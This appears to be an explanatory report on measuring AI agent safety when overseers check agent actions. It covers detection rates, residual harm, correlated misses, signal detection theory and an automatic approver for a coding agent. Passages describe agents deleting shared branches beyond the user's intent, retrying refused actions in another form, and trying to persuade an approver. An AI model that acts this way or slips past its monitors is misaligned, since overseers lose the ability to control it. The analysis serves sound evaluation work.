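# How the Overseer's Vigilance Affects Safety Results in AI Agent Evaluations

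## Agents, benchmarks and the overseers who check them

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by using software tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files or issuing refunds. Developers and researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the results. Some scores measure safety, meaning whether the agent did harm while carrying out the task. Many of these tests include an overseer, a person or program that sees the agent's proposed actions or finished work and can block or correct them.

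*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Anthropic about its coding agent, describes a typical case. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a program's code, and programmers keep some on their own machines and others on a server the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

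Suppose that a benchmark includes this request. The agent proposes the deletion, an overseer reads the command and refuses, and the branches remain. At the end of the run, a scoring program compares the server with its expected contents, finds nothing missing and records "safe". A less attentive overseer would have let the command through, and the result would have been "unsafe", even though the agent did the same thing in both runs.

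### What a benchmark runs and what it scores

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define an agent as a language model plus a harness, the software around it that assembles the model's input, calls the tools, tracks the state of the work and schedules checks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* adds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together. The rules about when to ask for permission are usually in the harness, so the same model can face a strict approver in one product and none in another.

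A benchmark task has defined inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at it is a trial, and evaluators often run several because a model's output varies from run to run. The transcript is the full record of a trial. The outcome is the state of the world at the end, which may differ from what the agent reports. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader, which may be code, another language model or a person, scores the transcript or the outcome.

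For coding tasks, the grader is often a set of software tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, a solution succeeds if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. These tests would not detect a branch missing from a server. Safety needs separate checks, so Wang and colleagues distinguish reliability (the agent completes the task) from safety (it completes the task within the rules, or stops safely). An agent that gives up halfway can be safe but useless. Some benchmarks include the rules in each task. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which covers business software, has graders that check for expected actions and a correct final state, as well as forbidden actions and changes.

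### The approval request

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes approval requests, in which an agent pauses midway through a task to ask the programmer for permission to run a command or change the code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls these runtime permission requests and includes requests to access outside resources.

The overseer usually sees the command and has to work out its effect, which can be hard. A request to run *setup.py*, a common name for an installation script, looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents that mishandled files, lists uninformative requests like this one as a factor in 31 of them. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, so there was no overseer.

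A harness that asks for approval of some actions but not others needs rules for sorting them. In the automatic mode that Anthropic describes, the agent may read files and edit code inside the project folder without approval, while shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to an approver. The escalation rate is the share of actions that reach the overseer. If the rules let a harmful action skip review, the overseer hasn't missed it, though the damage is the same. Evaluators can separately test how well a model judges when to ask. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a model decides, when an agent is about to act, whether the agent should carry on, ask for clarification or request approval.

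### Where the overseer comes in

An approver is an overseer who judges individual actions before they happen. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, has this role built in. According to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, an approver in Inspect can allow a tool call, allow it with changes, reject it, pass it to another approver or end the run. After a rejection, the model receives an explanation and can try something else. Whoever sets up the test decides which approver handles which tools, for example a person for shell commands and an automatic approver for the rest. By default, the automatic approver approves every call, so an evaluation can have an approver without any real oversight.

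A supervisor follows a run as it unfolds and chooses when to step in. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used language models as supervisors in the simulated back office of an online shop. Before each irreversible step, such as a refund, a cancellation or an e-mail, the supervisor reads the run so far and either lets the agent proceed or substitutes a different action. It does not know whether the run would have ended badly. Canale and Soulis included runs that would have ended well, so needless interventions also count against the supervisor. Like an approver, the supervisor sees an action before it takes effect, but it can intervene only once in a run, which offers 17 opportunities on average.

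A reviewer checks work after it is done, as programmers do when they read an agent's code before accepting it. In *AgencyBench* (2026), the reviewer is a program. If the agent has met six of ten requirements, the program returns the other four with reasons, and the agent tries again. Review suits work that someone can still correct, but it comes too late to save the branches on the server. Wu and colleagues also point out that a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code that the reviewer reads.

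We can't assume that someone who reviews an agent's code carefully also checks its approval requests carefully. In the survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentage is a rough guide.

People also steer agents before the agents propose any action. Salerno and colleagues cite interviews in which developers described setting limits in advance and planning jointly with the agent, alongside monitoring and later review. Limits and plans affect what the agent proposes, but they do not catch proposals it has already made, so a detection rate does not apply to them.

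### Overseers and graders

A grader also judges what the agent did, but the grader's verdict only changes a number in the results, whereas an overseer's refusal keeps the branches on the server. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats causal power as a condition of effective oversight, along with adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Someone who can only watch a risk come true cannot reduce it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes the same requirement by defining oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary.

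Graders usually have more information than overseers. In Canale and Soulis's simulated shop, the grader has the correct refund for every order, to the cent, while the supervisor has to work from the transcript. Unlike most human reviewers, the reviewing program in *AgencyBench* bases its feedback on the same list of requirements that determines the score, so it is unlikely to miss much that affects the score.

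Any of these parts may be at fault when a run fails. For *FINCOSMOS* (2026), an evaluation of agents in finance, experts reviewed 60 failed sessions and attributed 53 to the agent, 3 to the program that simulated the user and 4 to the evaluator. Parts other than the agent can also contribute to a success, most obviously through an overseer's timely refusal.

### Simulated users and simulated overseers

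In many tasks, the agent has to talk to someone, such as a customer who wants to return a parcel. Benchmarks commonly use a simulated user, a second language model instructed to play that person. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains how this works in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. The simulated user pursues a goal in conversation, and the agent reads and changes a database under the company's policies. The grader then checks whether the database ended in the one correct state and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

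A simulated overseer is a program that receives an agent's proposed actions or finished work and can block or correct them. A simulated user is not always an overseer. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, the simulated user reads the agent's replies but does not see its tool calls or the contents of the database, so it has no chance to refuse a deletion.

One program can be both the simulated user and the overseer. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated human that answers the agent's questions, comments on interim results, and authorizes or vetoes risky actions. The power to veto makes it an overseer, whatever its designers call it. A simulated customer that can say no when the agent asks whether to cancel an order is also overseeing that cancellation, even if it has only the agent's description to judge by.

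The roles of user and overseer also overlap outside the laboratory. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe that agents blur the line between the two when they ask their users for approval. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to tidy up branches must also notice when the agent's command would affect more than it should.

### Detection, misses and false alarms

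Suppose an overseer receives ten approval requests, four of them for harmful actions. The overseer blocks four requests, but not all of the blocked requests are for harmful actions.

| | Overseer blocks the action | Overseer allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action** | **Detection (3):** delete the team's branches; publish a password file; refund the same order twice | **Miss (1):** run an untested change on the live customer database |
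| **Harmless action** | **False alarm (1):** delete a temporary file that the agent itself created | **Correct approval (5):** run the tests; read a settings file; correct a spelling mistake; install a package the project already lists; send a receipt the customer requested |

The detection rate, which psychologists call the hit rate, is the share of harmful actions shown to the overseer that the overseer stops. Here it is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions shown to the overseer that the overseer blocks, here 1 out of 6, or about 17%. Engineers often report the false-negative rate instead of the detection rate, as Anthropic does for its automatic approver. This is the share of dangerous actions the approver lets through, or 100% minus the detection rate.

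A single accuracy figure would hide most of this. The overseer in the table judged eight of the ten requests correctly. Someone who approved all ten without reading them would have been right on six and stopped none of the harmful ones. If only one request in a hundred were harmful, that person would be right 99% of the time and still have a detection rate of zero.

Detection here means that the overseer stops the action, not just that it notices a problem. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that in 31% of them an agent or a checking tool had flagged a problem, but the response never removed the error. The sample contained only failures, so it doesn't measure how often a warning leads to a successful repair.

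The table's rows are less reliable than they look because someone has to decide which actions are harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. Whether deleting the branches on the server is harmful, for example, depends on whether the user meant those or the local copies. A benchmark's designer settles such questions beforehand, but an overseer at work may have to guess, so some apparent misses will be disagreements about what the user wanted.

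### What a result of "safe" leaves open

An agent may be rated "safe" on the branch task because it asked the user which branches to delete, or because it tried to delete them all and an alert overseer stopped it. Both results count equally toward the agent's score. Over 100 tasks, an agent that proposes one harmful action with nobody watching does as much damage as an agent that proposes ten under an overseer who stops nine.

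Overseers can differ enough in vigilance to affect safety results. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which paid testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands and Anthropic's automatic approver blocked 89% of the same commands. If those rates held for an agent that proposed ten dangerous commands, about nine would get past the testers and about one would get past the automatic approver.

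The scoring rule can add to the difficulty. On HAS-Bench tasks that involve protected actions, Wu and colleagues count a run as safe if no such action goes ahead without approval, so a careless approval satisfies the rule as well as a careful one.

Because the overseer might have missed an error, what a safety score shows about an agent depends on how many harmful actions the agent proposed and what share of them the overseer stopped. The label "safe" in a table of results doesn't include either number.

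## How a safety score changes with the share of errors the overseer catches

The residual harm rate, R, is the number of harmful actions per 100 tasks that take effect despite the overseer. Three numbers determine R: the number of harmful actions the agent attempts per 100 tasks (h), the share of those actions that the harness sends for approval (q), and the overseer's detection rate (d).

### Deriving the residual harm rate

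A harmful action can take effect by skipping review or by getting past the overseer. Of the h attempts, h(1 − q) skip review. The remaining hq reach the overseer, who misses a share 1 − d of them, so another hq(1 − d) go ahead. Adding the two gives

R = h(1 − q) + hq(1 − d) = h(1 − qd)

Suppose an agent attempts ten harmful actions, the harness sends eight of them for approval, and the overseer stops six of the eight. Then q is 0.8, d is 0.75, and four harmful actions take effect, two because nobody reviewed them and two because the overseer missed them.

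The share q differs from the escalation rate, which also counts harmless actions. A harness might escalate only 5% of an agent's actions and still have a q of 0.95 if its rules pick out the dangerous ones well. The formula leaves out false alarms, so an overseer who refuses everything has a perfect detection rate even though this stops all useful work. It also counts every harmful action equally, whether the action deletes a scratch file or a customer database.

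Safety engineers have long used the same arithmetic. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers describes layer of protection analysis, a method from the 1990s in which an analyst estimates how often a dangerous event starts and combines that with the probability that each protective layer fails when needed. If a tank would overflow once in ten years and its alarm system fails one time in ten, the analyst expects one overflow a century. The frequency of the starting event corresponds to h, and the probability that the protection fails corresponds to 1 − qd. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* defines a measure similar to qd, diagnostic coverage, as the rate of failures that diagnostic tests detect divided by the rate of all failures.

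Two recent papers on AI and computer security use similar models. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) assigns separate detection rates to each layer of a network's defences and to the human analyst who reviews the alerts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* adds up the same two routes to harm for coding agents, in a simulation where the reviewer becomes less reliable as requests pile up.

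### What a scoring rule implies about the overseer

Even if an evaluator never chooses a value of d, the scoring rule can imply one. If the rule treats every escalated action as safe, only the harmful actions that skip review lower the score. There are h(1 − q) of these, which is R with d set to 1. A rule that treats every approved action as safe has the same effect. Both rules give the agent the score it would earn under an overseer who catches every error. *Oversight Has a Capacity* lists the perfect reviewer among the false assumptions behind evaluations of approval rules.

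*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 110 ordinary office requests that could be carried out harmfully. In one, the agent has to schedule meetings about an employee's departure without revealing the resignation in a shared calendar. An agent passes if it finishes the job safely, or if it stops and asks the user before doing anything harmful. The benchmark is deliberately easy to pass, and the paper leaves what happens after the user answers to future work. An agent that asks a sensible question deserves some credit, but the pass rate reflects safety in real use only if users' answers always prevent the harm.

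With no overseer, every attempt takes effect, so d is 0 and R equals h. An approver that accepts every request gives the same result, even if the harness sends it every action. *OSGuard* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that operate a computer. Evaluators can run its tasks with the agent alone or with a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's actions. Running the agent alone shows how much harm it attempts, and running it with a guardrail shows how much harm remains with that particular guardrail.

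The choice of convention can change an agent's residual harm rate by a factor of 20, even when its behaviour stays the same. An agent with an h of 10 and a q of 0.95 has a rate of 10 under one convention and 0.5 under the other.

### Two agents that change places

In an invented example, Agent A attempts ten harmful actions per 100 tasks, and its harness sends 95% of them for approval. Agent B attempts four, and half of them skip review. If the overseer catches a share d of the harmful actions it reviews, the number that get through per 100 tasks is 10 − 9.5d for Agent A and 4 − 2d for Agent B.

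| Detection rate (d) | Agent A | Agent B | Less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | B |
| 0.136 | 8.7 | 3.7 | B |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 3.0 | B |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | equal |
| 0.89 | 1.5 | 2.2 | A |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | A |

When the residual harm rate is plotted against the detection rate, d, each agent's results form a straight line sloping down. As d rises from 0 to 1, A's line falls from 10 to 0.5 and B's falls from 4 to 2. The lines cross at the break-even detection rate of 0.8, where both agents have a residual harm rate of 2.4. B does less harm than A when the overseer's detection rate is below 0.8, and more when it is above.

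A benchmark that counts escalated actions as safe would rank A first, with a quarter of B's harm. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that detection rate, A would do more than twice as much harm as B. The automatic approver in the same experiment blocked 89%, which is above the break-even point, so A would do less harm than B. A company might therefore reasonably prefer B if its staff approve the requests and A if a program does, provided that those detection rates also hold for the errors these agents make.

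For any two agents, setting the two rates equal and solving for d gives

d* = (h_A − h_B) / (h_A q_A − h_B q_B)

which here is 6 / 7.5, or 0.8. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so it is enough to compare their ends. The order reverses somewhere in between exactly when one agent attempts more harm in total and the other lets more harm skip review. A attempts ten harmful actions to B's four, while B lets two skip review to A's 0.5.

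Small changes to the harness can remove the reversal. If B's harness sent 90% of its harmful actions for approval, only 0.4 per 100 tasks would skip review, and B would do less harm than A at every detection rate. If B never asked for approval, the break-even detection rate would be 6 / 9.5, or about 0.63, so B would still do less harm than A under any overseer who caught fewer than 63% of the harmful actions.

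*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates a break-even value for a related question, whether an agent and its reviewers together reach a required success rate. The study tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as deciding whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. Each system states its confidence, and cases below a threshold would go to a clinician. The overall success rate is the average of the success rates for unreviewed and reviewed cases, weighted by the share of cases in each group. Clinicians did not actually review the cases, so the study assumed that 90% of the reviewed ones would end correctly. The break-even value, calculated for each system, is the lowest review success rate at which it would still meet a target of 76%, with a margin for statistical error.

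Assuming reviewers resolve 90% of cases correctly, 15 of the 16 systems qualify, one of them only because it sends every case to a clinician. Their break-even review success rates range from 0.661 to 0.890. If reviewers resolved only 75% of cases correctly and nothing else changed, ten of the 15 would no longer qualify. GPT-5.4, with a break-even rate of 0.805, is one of those ten, while Claude Sonnet 5, which has almost the same accuracy without review, would still qualify because its rate is 0.677. The sixteenth system, GLM-5.2, sends only 10.9% of cases to review and would not qualify even with perfect reviewers. Most of the verdicts therefore depend on an assumed review success rate, which differs from a detection rate because it includes cases that the agent had already got right.

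### When the order cannot change

Suppose that two agents have the same q and face the same d. The ratio of their residual harm rates is

R_A / R_B = h_A(1 − qd) / h_B(1 − qd) = h_A / h_B

The factor 1 − qd cancels unless it is zero. Since q and d are both at most 1, it is zero only when both equal 1, meaning the overseer sees every harmful action and stops them all, so both rates are zero. In every other case, the agent that attempts more harm also does more harm, by the same ratio, and vigilance changes only the absolute level of harm.

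If A and B both had a q of 0.95, A would do 2.5 times as much harm as B at any detection rate. Their harm rates would be 10 and 4 with no overseer, and 0.5 and 0.2 with a perfect one. The constant ratio helps someone who only wants to know which agent is better, but a good overseer makes the difference harder to measure. On a benchmark of 110 tasks, the expected number of harmful actions without an overseer is 11 for A and 4.4 for B. With a perfect overseer, those numbers fall to 0.55 and 0.22, and the most likely result for either agent is no harm at all, so the agents' order in the results would be mostly luck.

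The proof fails when q differs between the agents, as in the example above. It also fails when the detection rate d differs, which can happen even with a single overseer because some errors are easier to see than others. Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the fault. Suppose the overseer catches 90% of A's errors, which are blatant, and 30% of B's, which are subtle. If q is 0.95 for both, A's residual harm rate is about 1.5 and B's is about 2.9, although A attempts far more harm.

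The rules for escalation can also change d. Chatrath and colleagues warn that the cases sent to review are not a random sample, and that a more selective rule may send harder ones. An evaluator who changes q therefore can't assume that d stays the same.

An agent's requests can also affect the overseer's attention. Two agents may attempt the same harmful actions and escalate the same share of them, while one also asks for approval of hundreds of harmless steps. If attention falls with load, the overseer will review that agent's harmful requests less attentively. The formula has no term for harmless requests, so it can account for their effect only through d.

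Finally, an agent may respond to being checked. After a refusal, it might drop the plan, which lowers h, or try the same thing in another form. If it makes three attempts and the overseer has an independent 80% chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping all three is 0.8³, or about 51%. Chatrath and colleagues note that evaluators can replay saved runs under different review rules if review comes after the agent has finished, but need new runs for each rule if the overseer steps in midway, because a refusal changes what the agent does next. So if an agent reacts to refusals, evaluators can't reliably draw its whole line from one set of saved runs.

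### How small misses add up

R is an average over many tasks. Someone about to start a long run may care more about the chance that at least one harmful action gets through. Let p be the chance that any one action is harmful. The chance that an action is harmful and also takes effect is p(1 − qd), so the chance that it does no harm is 1 − p(1 − qd). If the actions are independent, the chance that all n of them do no harm is that number multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one harmful action taking effect is therefore

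1 − (1 − p(1 − qd))ⁿ

If 1% of an agent's proposed actions are harmful, and an overseer reviews every action and catches 99% of the harmful ones, one action in 10,000 does harm on average. But the chance of at least one harmful action getting through is 9.5% over 1,000 actions and 63% over 10,000.

The same calculation works for the two invented agents. If each task takes 100 actions, A attempts one harmful action in every 1,000 (ten per 100 tasks), and B attempts one in every 2,500 (four per 100 tasks). The table shows the chance that at least one harmful action takes effect.

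| Detection rate (d) | A, 100 actions | B, 100 actions | A, 1,000 actions | B, 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 3.9% | 63.2% | 33.0% |
| 0.136 | 8.3% | 3.7% | 58.2% | 31.1% |
| 0.8 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |

The break-even detection rate stays at 0.8 however long the run is, because the agent with the higher chance of harm per action also has the higher chance over any number of actions. But a mediocre overseer leaves more risk in a longer run. If the overseer catches 80% of errors, A has a 2.4% chance of causing harm over 100 actions, which some users might accept, and about a one in five chance over 1,000.

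Even a perfectly vigilant overseer couldn't keep the chance of harm from A below 1% over 1,000 actions. That would require stopping about 99% of A's harmful attempts, and only 95% of them reach the overseer. To meet the target, the harness would have to escalate more of the attempts, or the agent would have to make fewer.

### Where misses are not independent

The formula for R holds even if the overseer's misses are not independent, because R is an expected count, which depends only on the average detection rate. We do assume independence when we raise a probability to the power n or multiply the miss rates of several overseers.

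Results from BARC-Bench show that an agent's errors can be far from independent. Li and colleagues ran every task five times, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was safe on all five attempts in 9.1% of tasks. If every attempt had the same independent chance of being safe, the 9.1% figure would imply a chance of about 62% per attempt, and the model would be safe at least once in 99% of tasks. It was safe at least once in only 51.8%, so it failed every time on almost half the tasks. Its errors cluster in particular situations, so a long run made up of those situations would be much more dangerous than the average suggests, and a run without them would be much less dangerous.

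An overseer's misses can cluster too. Suppose A's overseer is fully attentive in 80% of runs and approves everything in the other 20%. The average detection rate is 0.8, as before, but the chance of harm in a run of 1,000 actions is 16.5%, less than the 21.3% in the table. The expected number of harmful actions is the same, but they are concentrated in the careless runs, where A takes one harmful action per run on average. For such an overseer, the formula therefore overstates how often a run includes harm and understates how many harmful actions those runs contain.

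An early miss can also cause later ones. Wang and colleagues distinguish repeated exposure, where a longer run gives more chances for an error, from cascades, where one error influences several later events. If an agent builds on a file it wrongly changed, p rises after the first miss, and assuming a constant p underestimates the total damage.

When several overseers check the same action, treating their misses as independent can make a system look much safer than it is. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion, if their failures were independent. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, found the same reasoning in risk assessments for British fuel depots. One worker read a tank's gauge and a colleague checked the level by hand. The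 assessment gave each an error probability of one in 1,000 and multiplied them to get one in a million. Chambers and Pearson objected that people who work together at one site are likely to depend on each other, and that a second check may add little or nothing. They also thought one in 1,000 was optimistic for either worker alone.

Automated checks can have the same problem. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites measurements of a seven-layer defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In all fifteen pairs of layers that the researchers could compare, the two layers tended to miss the same attacks, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. More attacks got past the whole stack than the product of the layers' separate miss rates would predict. Most of the correlation disappeared among attacks of similar difficulty, which suggests the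 layers failed together because some attacks were hard for all of them.

For agent A, adding a second overseer with a detection rate of 0.8 would raise the combined detection rate to 0.96 if the two overseers' misses were independent, and the residual harm rate would fall from 2.4 to about 0.9. If both overseers missed exactly the same actions, the residual harm rate would stay at 2.4.

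## Signal detection theory and the two reasons an overseer misses errors

An overseer can miss an error for two reasons, and the detection rate, d, doesn't distinguish between them. A reviewer may approve a harmful command because it looks no different from a harmless one, or because it looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to justify interrupting the work. Signal detection theory, which radar researchers developed in the early 1950s and psychologists soon adopted, provides a separate measure of each.

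### Two distributions and a threshold

Suppose the overseer's impression of how dangerous each action looks could be written as a score. Harmful actions tend to score higher than harmless ones, but some harmful scripts look routine and some harmless deletions look alarming. A plot of the scores therefore shows two overlapping bell curves. The overseer sets a threshold and blocks every action that scores above it. The share of the harmful curve above the threshold is the detection rate, and the share of the harmless curve above it is the false-alarm rate.

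*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out the basic model, which assumes that both curves are normal distributions with the same spread. Sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between their means in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the curves coincide and the overseer can only guess, while at a d′ of 3 they barely overlap. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the means to the threshold. A positive c means the overseer needs strong evidence before objecting, and a negative c means it objects readily.

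Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the two rates are enough to calculate both numbers. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p below it, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If we measure scores from the midpoint, the harmful curve has its mean at d′/2 and the harmless curve at −d′/2. Then z(hit rate) is d′/2 − c, and z(false-alarm rate) is −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one from the other gives d′, and adding them gives −2c:

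d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

An overseer who stops three of four harmful actions and blocks one of six harmless ones has a d′ of about 1.6 and a c of about 0.15.

The formulas break down at rates of 0% and 100%, where z is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), a study in which people sorted images as hazardous or safe, uses a common correction that replaces 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. The correction has a large effect in small tests. An overseer who stops all of ten harmful actions gets a corrected hit rate of 95%, while one who stops all of 100 gets 99.5%, which adds 0.9 to d′.

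### Two overseers with the same detection rate

A senior engineer and a new employee might each stop half of an agent's harmful actions. The engineer understands the commands well but objects only when almost certain, so she blocks 0.1% of harmless actions. Her d′ is 3.1 and her c is 1.5. The new employee blocks 40% of harmless actions, which gives a d′ of 0.25 and a c of 0.13.

Their manager now asks both to catch 90% of harmful actions by objecting more readily. At that rate, the engineer would also block about 3.5% of harmless actions. The new employee would block 85% of them, which would stop most of the agent's work. Objecting more readily is therefore enough for the engineer, but the new employee needs training or better information about what the commands do.

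The operating curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold the overseer could set. Each value of d′ has its own curve, and the table gives the detection rate at a few points on four of them.

| Sensitivity (d′) | 1% false alarms | 10% false alarms | 30% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 9% | 39% | 68% |
| 2 | 37% | 76% | 93% |
| 3 | 75% | 96% | 99% |

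A detection rate therefore means little without the matching false-alarm rate. The invented Agents A and B do equal harm at a detection rate of 0.8. An overseer with a d′ of 3 reaches that rate while blocking 1.5% of harmless actions, but one with a d′ of 2 has to block 12%, and one with a d′ of 1, 44%.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

In 2026 Anthropic described an automatic approver that uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the approver to make a bad decision. It also removes the tools' outputs, where an attacker might have planted instructions. In stage 1 the model follows instructions to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word verdict. If it flags an action, the same model reads the same material again in stage 2 and reasons step by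 step before it decides.

| | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 6.6% | 8.5% | 2.9 | −0.07 |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% | 3.6 | 0.85 |

For stage 1, z(93.4%) is 1.51 and z(8.5%) is −1.37, so d′ is 2.88 and c is −0.07. For both stages together, z(83%) is 0.95 and z(0.4%) is −2.65, so d′ is 3.61 and c is 0.85.

Stage 2 lowers the detection rate from 93.4% to 83% because it lets through about 11% of the harmful actions that stage 1 flags. It also lets through about 95% of the harmless ones, which reduces the false-alarm rate to 0.4%. Anthropic could have reached the same false-alarm rate by raising the threshold of stage 1, but d′ would have stayed at 2.9 and the approver would have missed 41% of harmful actions instead of 17%. The extra reasoning in stage 2 improves the approver's sensitivity, and the higher criterion accounts for the additional misses.

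These values are imprecise because the miss rates come from only 52 harmful actions. The false-alarm rates come from a separate set of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The full pipeline's 17% miss rate is nine actions out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. That uncertainty alone puts its d′ anywhere from 3.2 to 4.0. The 6.6% miss rate for stage 1 isn't a whole number of actions out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to detect.

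Anthropic also tested the approver on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders, and the full pipeline missed 5.7% of them. Combined with the same false-alarm rate, this gives a d′ of 4.2 and a c of 0.54. The criterion is lower than 0.85 even though nobody changed the approver's settings between the tests. This is because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which moves when the harmful actions are easier to spot. Comparing false-alarm rates on the same harmless actions is a safer way to find out whether an overseer has become more lenient.

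The full pipeline also can't reach every point on the curve for a d′ of 3.6. On that curve, a false-alarm rate of 8.5% corresponds to a detection rate of 98.7%. But the pipeline's detection rate can't exceed 93.4%, however strict stage 2 is, because stage 2 never reviews the harmful actions that stage 1 clears.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful and the full pipeline reviews 100,000 actions. It blocks 83 of the 100 harmful ones. It also blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 400. Only 83 of its 483 alarms are correct, which is about 17%. (The match with the 17% miss rate is a coincidence.)

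| Share of actions that are harmful | Correct alarms, stage 1 alone | Correct alarms, both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

The approver's d′ and c are the same in every row, and only the base rate, the share of actions that are harmful, changes. A person who receives these alarms may conclude that the approver performs poorly, when in fact harmful actions are rare.

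The base rate also affects the test's measured false-alarm rate. If one in 1,000 of Anthropic's ordinary tool calls was harmful, the set of 10,000 contained about ten harmful actions, and about eight of the 40 alarms counted as false were correct. Correcting this would raise d′ only from 3.6 to 3.7.

### Where to set the threshold

Blocking an action prevents a loss if the action is harmful and causes a smaller one if it is harmless. The best threshold balances these expected costs. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) derives it from the base rate and the ratio of costs and benefits. In a simple version that counts only the costs of errors, the overseer should object when the evidence is more than β times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a harmless one, where

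β = (share harmless / share harmful) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

In the equal-spread model, the matching criterion is c = ln(β) / d′. Rare harm raises the best criterion, and costly harm lowers it.

We can also run the calculation backwards, starting from a criterion and working out how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify it. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the full pipeline's criterion of 0.85 is the best choice when a miss is about 47 times as bad as a false alarm. The criterion of stage 1 alone would be best if a miss were about 1,200 times as bad. Losing a team's branches could well be worse than 47 unnecessary refusals, especially since a refused agent usually tries another way. But each false alarm does more harm when there are many of them, because Anthropic stops the agent after 20 refusals in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent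 would reach that limit after reviews of about 235 harmless actions, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%.

The dependence on base rates makes an overseer's detection rate on a benchmark hard to apply to everyday work. Suppose an overseer has a d′ of 2 and always uses the best criterion, and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. On a benchmark where half the actions are harmful, this overseer would stop 99.8% of the harmful actions and also block 83% of the harmless ones. In everyday work where one action in 1,000 is harmful, the same overseer would stop only 31% of the harmful actions, even though the criterion would still be the best one. Real people don't adjust their criterion this precisely, but a test full of harmful actions may still greatly overstate the share they would stop in ordinary use.

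### People who work behind an alarm

Many overseers see the evidence only after a program has screened it. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement for automated factories, airliner flight decks and power plant control rooms. They describe the person as an "alerted monitor" who works with an automated subsystem that judges whether conditions are normal. A programmer who receives only the actions a classifier has flagged has much the same job.

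*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that such a person should use two criteria, a lower one when the alarm sounds and a higher one when it is silent. Anthropic's error rates indicate roughly how far apart the two should be. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Without an alarm system, β is about 20. After an alarm from the full pipeline, the chance of harm rises to 17% and β falls to about 0.1, so the person should block the action unless their evidence favours harmlessness by more than ten to one. When the alarm is silent, β is about 117, and the person should rarely object. This assumes that the person has evidence of their own. Someone who reads the same text as the classifier and makes the same mistakes adds much less.

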